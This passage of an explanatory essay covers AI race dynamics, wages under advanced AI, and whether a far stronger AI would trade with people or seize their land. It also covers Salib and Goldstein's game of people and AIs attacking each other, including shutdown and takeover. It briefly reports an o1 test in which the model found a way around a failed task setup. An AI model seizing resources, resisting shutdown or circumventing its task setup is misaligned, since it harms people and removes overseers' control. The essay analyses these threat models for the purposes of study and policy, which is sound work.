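Trade policy has been just as mixed. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can change only its own speed, but export controls slow the other side down and so might give the leader time for safety work, if it chooses to use the time that way. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A government that cared only about winning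 the race would be unlikely to make that deal.

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that developers have already published and doesn't cover foreigners who use Chinese models over the internet. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. A government that expected the AI race to have one decisive winner would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their models away. The policy makes more sense if China wants foreign customers and influence as well as a lead.

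The US and Chinese governments have cooperated a little. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and a year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI. Pachocki wants international coordination to become a top priority, and an OpenAI policy plan calls for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

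Within each country, companies face some rules. OpenAI has published a governance framework to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Political pressure may also have had an effect, since OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. But companies also try to shape the rules that bind them. Pachocki suggests that outside auditors could enforce mandatory safety standards, but the New York legislator Alex Bores has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

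### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing. People who think they are in a winner-takes-all contest are more likely to cut corners on safety and less likely to cooperate, so describing AI as a race can help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended presenting AI as a shared project instead.

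Whether speeches about a rival affect a race depends on which game the competitors are playing. They make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where building is the better choice whatever the rival does, but they can decide the outcome of a stag hunt. Suppose two countries will each hold back as long as they are at least 80% sure that the other will, and both are 85% sure. A minister in one country then announces that the other will never pause, and his government's confidence drops to 75%. His country starts building, and the other sees this and builds too. The minister's prediction then appears correct, even though his announcement led both countries to build.

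Something similar has happened with weapons. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

Competition in AI is real. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that such a "glittering prize" makes restraint very difficult. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged the competition, noting that companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced ambitions to lead the world in AI. But people who use the word "race" tend to assume that there is a single finish line, and competition for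 customers doesn't have to have one.

Developers use the same reasoning to explain why they build systems that frighten them. Pachocki says OpenAI sought far more computing power from about 2017 because it thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He also calls racing ahead whatever the consequences "absurd", and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. These views are consistent, but every developer can give the same justification, and if they all act on it, each one creates the danger that the others cite.

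OpenAI's leaders now use race reasoning to argue for limits as well. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, so all developers should follow the same rules.

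How companies respond when a rival slows down can help show whether competitive pressure is real or a self-fulfilling belief. Companies driven by the prize should take advantage of the pause, while those driven by fear of the rival should slow down too once they are convinced the pause is real. The months after OpenAI's August pause offer a little support for both explanations. Google kept up its rapid releases, while Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Nobody outside the two companies knows what they would have done if OpenAI had not paused.

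It would also help to know what developers believed about one another and how accurate those beliefs were. If internal documents showed that companies cut safety tests because they expected launches that their rivals had not planned, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would look much stronger. If rivals usually were planning those launches, the defenders of the race model would have the better case. A developer with a large and secure lead would provide another test, because if it kept hurrying, pressure from a close rival couldn't be the reason.

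A pause is a good test of the race models only if rivals know how long it will last. When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, it didn't say when its largest training run would resume.

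## Comparative advantage and human wages

The race models stop once somebody has built a powerful AI. Some economists are optimistic about what could follow, and argue that people could keep their jobs, perhaps very good ones, even if AI becomes better than they are at everything. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. You have a comparative advantage in a task if you can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if you are worse at it. Ricardo's theorem is sound and can apply to AI, but it doesn't determine anyone's wage.

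### Two traders and two tasks

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. So the person has a comparative advantage in cooking, and the AI has one in writing reports.

A person and an AI each work ten hours a day, and at first each divides the day equally between cooking meals and producing reports. Then the person cooks all day and trades five of her ten meals to the AI for 15 reports.

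| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 meals, 5 reports | 5 meals, 15 reports |
| AI | 100 meals, 500 reports | 100 meals, 510 reports |

Because the AI gets five meals from her, it has to cook only 95. That saves it a quarter of an hour, in which it writes 25 more reports. It gives her 15 of them in exchange for the meals and keeps 10.

The proof works for other numbers too. Suppose the AI must give up *m* reports to cook a meal and the person must give up *n*, where *m* is larger. At any price between *n* and *m*, she receives more reports for a meal than she gave up to cook it, and the AI gives her fewer than it would have given up to cook the meal itself. In the example above, any price between one and five reports benefits both. Both can gain unless the two opportunity costs are equal, as they would be if the AI were exactly 100 times as fast at both tasks.

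Let *r* be the price of an AI-hour. A customer can get 20 meals for *r*, so nobody will pay a person more than *r*/20 for an hour of cooking (leaving aside the ingredients) or *r*/100 for an hour of writing reports. If *r* is $400, she can earn up to $20 an hour as a cook and $4 as a writer. If *r* is $1, those limits fall to 5 cents and 1 cent. Cooking is the better choice at both prices, as the theorem predicts, but at the lower price she earns at most $2 for a 40-hour week.

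Whether a worker can live on 5 cents an hour depends on the price of AI and on the price of things that AI can't make more plentiful. An AI-cooked meal would also cost 5 cents, so an hour's work would still buy one. If everything else she needed had become cheaper by the same proportion, she would be no worse off. But rent might not fall with the price of AI. A $40-a-night room would take two hours' work at $20 an hour, but 800 hours at 5 cents.

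### The case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He compares it to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because he makes more money by spending his limited time on deals. AI is similarly limited by compute, the computing power it runs on. The supply of compute is always finite, and people can work without it.

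In Smith's main example, a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would waste $1,000. The human doctor therefore gets the work, even though the AI is five times better at it.

Some readers told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that plentiful AI would make society richer, that richer people would want more, and that their demand would keep raising AI's opportunity cost. If income reached $10 million per person, he suggested, people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

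That could happen, but growing demand doesn't guarantee a high price. The price depends on the least valuable job for which someone still buys compute. Once there is enough compute to do all the engineering worth $2,000, the next unit goes to something less valuable, such as medicine. Smith's doctor keeps her income only if people find valuable new uses for AI as fast as manufacturers make chips.

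Smith called his happy outcome possible but not guaranteed. It requires a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. Chips meet this condition, but energy and land don't. If AI's owners could turn any amount of electricity into more AI, they might bid up the price of electricity until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thought governments would probably prevent this. He also doubted that energy was the main constraint, because chip factories have become far more expensive while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as support for some legal limit on data centres' use of land and energy.

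Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* relies more on history. Machines have taken over almost everything that workers did in 1800, yet by his account workers' share of economic output has stayed between 50% and 60%. Automation made people richer, so they bought more of everything, including things that took a lot of labour to make. It also gave each worker more equipment and created new tasks. Tabarrok adds that population growth and better communications have already made ordinary workers compete with millions of people who are better at everything. Ordinary workers' incomes rose anyway, because a brilliant person can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time.

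In 2025 Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built an online tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. It shows that people should do some of the work even if the AIs are much better at all of it. Critics thought he was offering reassurance about superintelligence. One defender replied that Krier was talking about AGI, although the tool also had a section on superintelligence. Krier himself said comparative advantage wasn't enough to ensure that people flourish. He has since estimated that the period in which people and AI both contribute to a wide range of work will last ten to twenty years. His optimism depends on a person and an AI together doing better than the AI alone, which becomes less likely as AI improves.

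### Horses

The usual reply to all three is that comparative advantage didn't save horses. According to a passage quoted in *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Smith acknowledges that horses' comparative advantage in pulling things wasn't enough. Stables took up valuable city land and horses needed a lot of care, and after the car arrived, their owners had better uses for the land and labor.

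*Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same point about people. They could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks while most of them lost their jobs and the rest earned a fraction of what they earn now. This happens in the cooking example when *r* falls to $1 and rents stay the same.

Tabarrok replied that people, unlike horses, can learn to use new technology, and that they own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. In 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had likewise argued that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks, which horses never had. That advantage explains why tractors and computers didn't make people redundant, but the argument is weaker for an AGI, which could learn the new tasks too. The ownership argument is stronger, but it applies only to people who own something, and they would be fine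 even without a job.

### What happens when workers can be copied

Smith's venture capitalist needs a secretary because there is only one of him. If he could run a copy of himself for $1 an hour, he would have the copy do the typing.

Suppose an AI earns $400 an hour writing reports, and its owner can run another copy for $1 an hour. The second copy can cook while the first keeps writing, so the opportunity cost of an hour of AI cooking is $1, not $400 in lost reports. A human who cooks a twentieth as fast can then earn no more than 5 cents an hour. If every chip is already busy, the owner can't run another copy, and the opportunity cost stays at $400. But then anyone who can build and run another machine for $1 an hour makes a profit of $399 an hour, which is a strong reason to build more.

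Tabarrok's comparison to brilliant people has the same problem. Brilliant people take about twenty years to raise, and nobody can produce another million of them on demand. In *The economics of transformative AI*, a published lecture, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek argues that for most of history land was scarce and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made human labour the scarce factor, he says, and AI could end that scarcity by making labour something we can reproduce.

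Whether copying ruins wages depends on how fast the supply of AI grows compared with the demand for it. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shows that two well-supported economic principles lead to opposite predictions about the price of AGI. One is that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. When a population grows, people find new, productive work for the extra workers, so labour stays valuable. If the same is true of AGI, its price will stay high. The other principle is that when demand for a manufactured product rises, companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. AGI runs on chips, electricity and robots, which companies can produce in this way, so its price should fall.

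Byrnes complains that each side treats its favourite principle as unstoppable and ignores the other. At any moment, the price of AGI depends on whether entrepreneurs are finding new uses for it faster than manufacturers are producing it. If both happen very quickly, the economy more than doubles every year, which is ridiculous according to a third traditional principle. He guesses that running a superhuman AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour, and even at 10 cents, the cook in the example would earn half a cent.

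In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), Byrnes blames the confusion on how economists are trained. Economists learn one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, but AGI does the work of labour and can be manufactured like capital. Some economists who commented on the essay agreed, while another found it uncharitable and pointed out that a growing group of economists study AI of this kind. Smith and Byrnes mostly disagree about the future price of compute, which Ricardo's theorem can't determine.

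Even a high price might not keep the cook employed, because employing people takes time. The AI in the example cooks a meal in three minutes. If explaining the job to her and checking the result takes longer than that, the AI does better to cook the meal itself. This holds for any value of *r*, since the time the AI spends on her becomes more valuable along with the rest of its time. Byrnes compares people in a world of advanced AI to a moody seven-year-old whom the owners of a high-tech factory would pay to keep out.

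People may still prefer a human for some things. Chess programs have been unbeatable for years, yet tournament players are still mostly human. Byrnes accepts that such jobs could survive, but notes that they don't bring in money from outside. If people earn money only by serving one another and spend some of it on goods made by AI, their money will run out unless they have another source of income, such as shares or a state pension.

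### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all the work in the economy and the supply of compute kept growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that people or machines must do more and more of, or else growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are growing food, producing energy and doing scientific research. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing even if the amount of it stays the same. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

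AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, although Ricardo's theory might suggest that AI would specialise in some of it and people in the rest. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people did all the farming. As compute grew, the amount of engineering would keep rising while the amount of food stayed the same. Food would become so valuable that it would be profitable to move some of the compute into farming. Restrepo points out that even in Ricardo's theory only one of the two countries has to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

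People can still farm, but they now compete with machines. If an hour of a farmer's work would take a machine 50 units of compute, and each unit would otherwise produce $1 worth of goods, that hour saves $50 worth of compute. Employers won't pay her more than that, and competition between them keeps them from paying less. This generalizes the *r*/20 rule. People in supplementary jobs that AI hasn't taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would use AI instead.

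Wages therefore stop rising with the economy. If *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work and *Q* is the compute that exists, labour's share of income is at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 100 units. Workers' share is at most 50% when *Q* is also 100, 10% when *Q* is 900, and 1% when *Q* is 9,900. If the value of a unit of compute stays constant, workers can earn the same amount throughout while the economy grows to 50 times its initial size. The rest goes to whoever owns the computers, so Restrepo discusses sharing it through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

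By Restrepo's figures, that world is some way off. He puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all our computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. That supports Smith's view that compute is scarce, at least for now. But an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job, and Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

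Restrepo also proves that total wages don't fall below their level before AGI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise total output, so they must already be contributing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone. The proof covers workers as a group, and some of them could still earn much less than before.

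It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone need land, they have to outbid AI for it. Restrepo concedes that the proof then fails for wages, though he shows that wages and land income combined would still rise, which would mainly benefit landowners. *Wages under superintelligence* makes a similar argument about machinery. Suppose an AI can grow $50,000 worth of potatoes a year with a certain machine, and a farmer can grow $30,000 worth. The AI can offer more rent for the machine than her whole crop is worth, so she is left with what she can grow by hand. Under the paper's stylised assumptions, this happens even if the AI economy is building new machines very quickly.

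The model also assumes that markets are competitive and that AI owners pay people for their work instead of taking what they have. Kulveit criticises this sort of assumption in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*.

How wages reach their final level depends on whether compute or knowledge of how to automate jobs is scarce. If researchers already know how to automate a job but compute is scarce, employers automate it gradually, workers move to other tasks, and total wages rise steadily. If compute is plentiful but researchers are still working out how to automate the job, employers switch to AI as soon as the method works. Workers whose skills AI can't yet replace may earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when AI can do the last of their tasks. Smith describes a similar result in a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where high-paid specialists are confined to fewer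 and fewer tasks before their wages suddenly drop.

### What has happened to wages so far

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. A different measure, labour's share of nonfarm business output, fell from 55.3% at the beginning of 2025 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It was between 60% and 66% for much of the period after the Second World War, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

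These figures count against Tabarrok's claim that labour's share is stable. He attributed its apparent decline since the 1990s to statistics that omit benefits such as health insurance, but both measures include benefits.

They fit Restrepo's prediction better, but they aren't good evidence for his explanation. Labour's share of income began its long decline in the early 2000s, well before AI could do much office work, and economists disagree about how much of the decline came from automation, workers' weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If workers start with half of all income, and their pay rises by 3% while all other income rises by 10%, their share drops to 48.4%.

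US hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, while inflation was 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because many people left the labour force. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire, while others were alarmed. In June, *Yes, AI could steal your job* (The Irish Times, 2026) had described a labour market with little hiring, firing or quitting, despite regular headlines about AI layoffs.

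AI is also creating some jobs. Manufacturers added 13,000 in November, helped by heavy investment in AI, because building the equipment requires human workers for now.

None of this tests the models directly, because they describe AI that can do everything, which current systems can't. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of radiologists. Algorithms can read chest X-rays better than radiologists can, but radiologists also talk to patients, work with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. As long as AI does only part of the job, it can make the rest of their work more valuable. Low unemployment today is therefore compatible with both Smith's optimism and the version of Restrepo's model in which wages hold up until AI learns the last task.

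A better test would be to look at pay in jobs that AI can already do from start to finish. If Restrepo is right, pay in those jobs should fall with the price of compute, even while employment elsewhere looks healthy.

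## Whether a far stronger AI would trade with people or take what they have

The cook whose wage falls to 5 cents an hour might still own a house and some savings. Some optimists think comparative advantage would protect those too. They argue that if even a superintelligence gains from trading with people, it has a selfish reason to let them live and keep their property. This claim and the one about wages could each be true without the other. An AI that cared about people might keep them safe after their labour had lost all its value, and an AI that paid people well might later take their land because it had found a better use for it.

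Ricardo's theorem compares trading with producing everything alone. It leaves out the option of taking the other side's goods by force, so it can't settle whether a far stronger AI would trade with people.

### When taking pays better than trading

Suppose an AI produces 100 units a year of whatever it values, and people use their own land and power stations to produce 10 units for themselves. Trade would add 2 units a year to the AI's income and 3 to theirs. The AI could instead seize the land and power stations and get another 20 units a year from them. Spread over time, the weapons, damage and risk of losing would reduce the AI's income by *c* units a year.

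| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| They leave each other alone | 100 | 10 |
| They trade | 102 | 13 |
| The AI takes everything | 120 − *c* | 0 |

Ricardo's theorem covers the first two rows and correctly implies that both sides prefer trade. But the AI prefers trade to seizure only if 102 is more than 120 − *c*, so seizure must cost more than 18 units a year.

Trade does little to protect people in this example. Without trade, the AI would leave people alone if seizing their property cost more than 20 units, and trade lowers that threshold only to 18. If trade were worth 15 units to the AI, the threshold would fall to 5. People's safety therefore depends on how much the AI values their work, how much it values their property, and how much seizing that property would cost.

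A war usually has to be fought only once, but the winner can use the land every year. If the AI discounts the future at 5% a year, an extra 18 units a year forever is worth 18/0.05 = 360 units today. Trade would be the better choice only if a single war used up more than three and a half years of the AI's total output.

### Ants and mosquitoes

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that the main obstacle is that we can't communicate with ants, not that they are weak or have nothing to offer. They could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into cracks that no human hand can reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. We can't get most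 of these services by force, and we don't buy them because we can't tell ants what we want and they may be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so the main obstacle wouldn't apply.

Grace is right about ants, but the comparison leaves out most of the reason to worry that an AI would take what people have. Killing ants gets us, in her words, "their dirt" and a few crumbs, while people own farmland, mines and power stations that an AI could use without any people. We destroy even an ant nest when someone wants to build a house there. Grace also concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything we can. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while, perhaps even after AI has become very powerful.

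In a 2025 online argument about comparative advantage, one commenter used mosquitoes as an example. If we could make a deal with them, we might supply them with stored cattle blood and they would stop biting us. That could well be cheaper than exterminating them, which would be very difficult and might damage ecosystems. The commenter concluded that trade fails because the two sides can't coordinate, and that a stronger party should get what it wants in whichever way takes the fewest resources, which need not be violence.

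This is a sound objection to the idea that the strong always destroy the weak. But the mosquitoes offer only to stop hurting us, so the deal is closer to protection money than to Ricardo's kind of trade. People could get such a deal from an AI only while they could still hurt it.

The commenter also argued that better technology might make feeding mosquitoes cheaper as fast as it made exterminating them cheaper. If blood costs $1 billion a year and extermination costs $50 billion, halving both prices doesn't change which is the better deal. With people and AI, however, the better deal could easily change, because a more capable AI would probably find people easier to defeat and would have more valuable uses for the land they live on. Another commenter objected that an AI would have to keep giving up land and energy to let people live, but would have to kill them only once. The first commenter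 replied that the mosquitoes were meant only to show that the strong don't always wipe out the weak, and declined to argue about AI further.

### Colonists and Native Americans

Yudkowsky uses the European settlement of America as a counterexample to the hope that trade protects the weaker side. He writes that Europeans did not find it most profitable to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". Others reply that the two sides traded a great deal. Europeans bought furs and deerskins, Massachusetts for a time accepted Native shell beads as legal currency, and colonists and governments purchased large areas of land.

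*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explains how either trade or seizure could happen. In its model, settlers and tribes with rival claims to land compare what they would lose by fighting with what they would lose by negotiating. According to The American Conservative's summary, better weapons on one side make violence more likely, while clear land rights that other tribes recognise make bargaining more likely.

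The historical record partly supports the model. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans than it fought battles with them in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Settlers who wanted land then usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The government created a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Settlers could now leave much of the fighting to the army and much of the expense to taxpayers.

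Other things changed in the same period, including the number of settlers, so the army can't explain everything. Treaty counts also overstate how much of the earlier dealing was voluntary, because a tribe might sign when it expected to lose a war. Still, the history fits the payoff table better than it fits either slogan about trade. The two sides had things to sell each other throughout, but this didn't protect the tribes' land once it became easy to take.

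### A little sunlight

Some people still make Tipler's argument that a superintelligence would have too much else in the solar system to bother with Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) replies that an AI would need a reason to give up even a trivial amount of sunlight. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

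Selling Arnault something for $77 isn't easy either. If it were a cookie, to use Yudkowsky's example, Arnault would have to value it at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people who hoped to trade for their sunlight would have to use it to produce something the AI valued more than anything it could produce itself with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

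Earth's tiny share of the Sun's output also works in people's favour. An AI that already had the rest would gain so little from Earth's share that seizing it wouldn't be worth even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanently losing half its income. Even a very slight fondness for people might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive, since 800 gigawatts would power eight billion human bodies, but argues that someone has to make it care, because the size of the solar system won't.

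The timing of an AI's decision matters more than Earth's share of the resources it could eventually control. It would probably have to decide what to do about people long before it could surround the Sun. At that point, Earth's factories and power stations would be almost everything within its reach, and seizing them might multiply its resources many times over. It might also expect people to build a rival if it left them alone.

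The argument also depends on the AI always wanting more energy. Yudkowsky defends this assumption partly by pointing to the market. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and got the answer anyway. That is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but persistence at an assigned task falls far short of always wanting more energy.

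### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

Some legal scholars ask whether people should respect an AI's property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that have goals people don't share, can plan strategically, and could either win or lose a fight with humanity. They treat people and AIs as two players, each of which can attack or ignore the other.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
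|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People ignore AIs | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently depriving people of power. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. People do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each side a third of what it would get if both held back.

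Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes this worse. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer can delete it whenever a more obedient replacement is available, and the police will take the developer's side. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it because it already expects to lose everything.

A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help. People would still make the AI work for them, but they would have to leave it more than 1,000 to make obedience better for it than rebellion. They would also have to keep more than 3,000, or leaving it alone would be better for them. If an unopposed attack yields 5,000, people can keep 3,500 and leave the AI 1,500. If it yields 3,999, no division meets both conditions. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs people money every day they keep it.

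Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. If either side failed to deliver, a court could order it to pay. In their model, each successful exchange is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than 5,000 units, more than it could have won by attacking.

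### How strong the incentive is

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because nobody could sue an AI after it had overthrown the government. A court can punish an AI for breaking an ordinary contract, such as one to deliver a vaccine, but only the prospect of future trade deters an attack. It therefore matters a great deal how Salib and Goldstein calculate the value of that trade.

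They don't discount future gains, and write that discounting would generally just require more rounds. More rounds aren't always enough. If each round is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of 3-unit gains adds up to only 300, and trade never catches up with an attack. For the series to be worth 5,000, the value would have to fall by less than 0.06% per round. This is plausible if a round takes a day, since it allows a discount rate of about 20% a year, but not if a round takes a year. The model works only if a year of trade is worth a large fraction of everything an attacker could seize.

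In the model, an attacker also ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks. One that had already earned 6,000 from trade would lose those earnings and end up 1,000 poorer. A real attacker might well keep the computing power or vaccines it had already bought. It would then compare what it would gain by attacking only with the trade still to come.

Salib and Goldstein note that mutual attack is still an equilibrium even if trade is worth more than 5,000, because the new game is a stag hunt. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, each side should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. That threshold falls to 50% at 6,000 and to about 17% at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large. They also recommend granting the rights early, while people can still take everything an AI produces, because people would show that they mean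 to cooperate by giving up that advantage.

They cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, neither side could cheaply replace everything the other produced.

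### A widening gap in power

Salib and Goldstein describe a war between people and AI that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from war and people can expect 4%. A peaceful deal is still possible, but people can't keep more than 24%. If the AI is 99.9% sure to win and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, people can keep at most about 1.1%.

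An AI that keeps getting stronger could keep demanding better terms from people. People who saw this coming might attack while they still had a chance, and the AI might attack first to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this conflict because it makes both sides richer. But both sides can get richer while the AI gains strength faster than people do, and the AI can spend its earnings on more computing power or on weapons.

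Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without supervision, and AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This would raise *c* in the payoff table, but only if the AI still needed new chips and couldn't disable the system first.

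Salib and Goldstein argue that these rights are unlikely to make war more probable, because war is almost certain without them. That follows from their first game, but they acknowledge that the situation could be a stag hunt from the start, in which case giving AIs property might add a danger that people could have avoided. They also accept that the rights could make a later war worse by giving a moderately powerful AI time to become overwhelming. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI that people consider for rights is already that powerful.

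### What secure property depends on

Arguments that trade will protect people usually assume that each side keeps what it owns until it agrees to sell. Economists can reasonably assume this when they study shops and wages in a well-governed country. But people can easily forget they are making the assumption, even when it is false. The economic historians Carlos, Feir and Redish argue that neglecting the dispossession of Indigenous nations leads to misunderstanding core themes in American economic history.

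A person owns her house because a land registry records it as hers, and because courts and police will act on that record. This protects her from an AI only if the government can tell when the AI has cheated her and is able and willing to overpower it. All of this becomes harder if AI systems run the registry, advise the judges and control the army's weapons. A theorem about gains from trade can't show that the government would still be in charge, because it assumes that nobody steals.

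Powerful AIs might maintain a legal system to protect themselves from one another. People could benefit if the AIs feared that robbing humans would make everyone's property less secure. But a legal system can protect some owners well and exclude others. American courts enforced contracts and land titles among settlers during the decades when the army was taking land from Native Americans.

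## Growth models, interest rates and the speed of AI progress

People would need time to build institutions that could protect them from a far stronger AI. How much time they get depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts thirty years, governments can watch early systems fail and change the rules, and researchers can try a safety method on one generation of models before they depend on it for the next. If it lasts six months, researchers may have to depend on methods that have worked only on much weaker systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, so people would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer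 with a small technical lead could end up far more powerful than its rivals.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself into a superintelligence very quickly. Hanson expected many organisations to improve AI gradually and to learn from one another, as they had with earlier technologies. Human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs all seemed relevant, but people disagreed about how to interpret them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on investment in intelligence. Each side could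 then state formally which models of intelligence growth it thought history had ruled out.

### When AI research pays for itself

The simplest curve of this kind has one parameter, *r*. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. Quality means how much work AI can do on a given number of chips.

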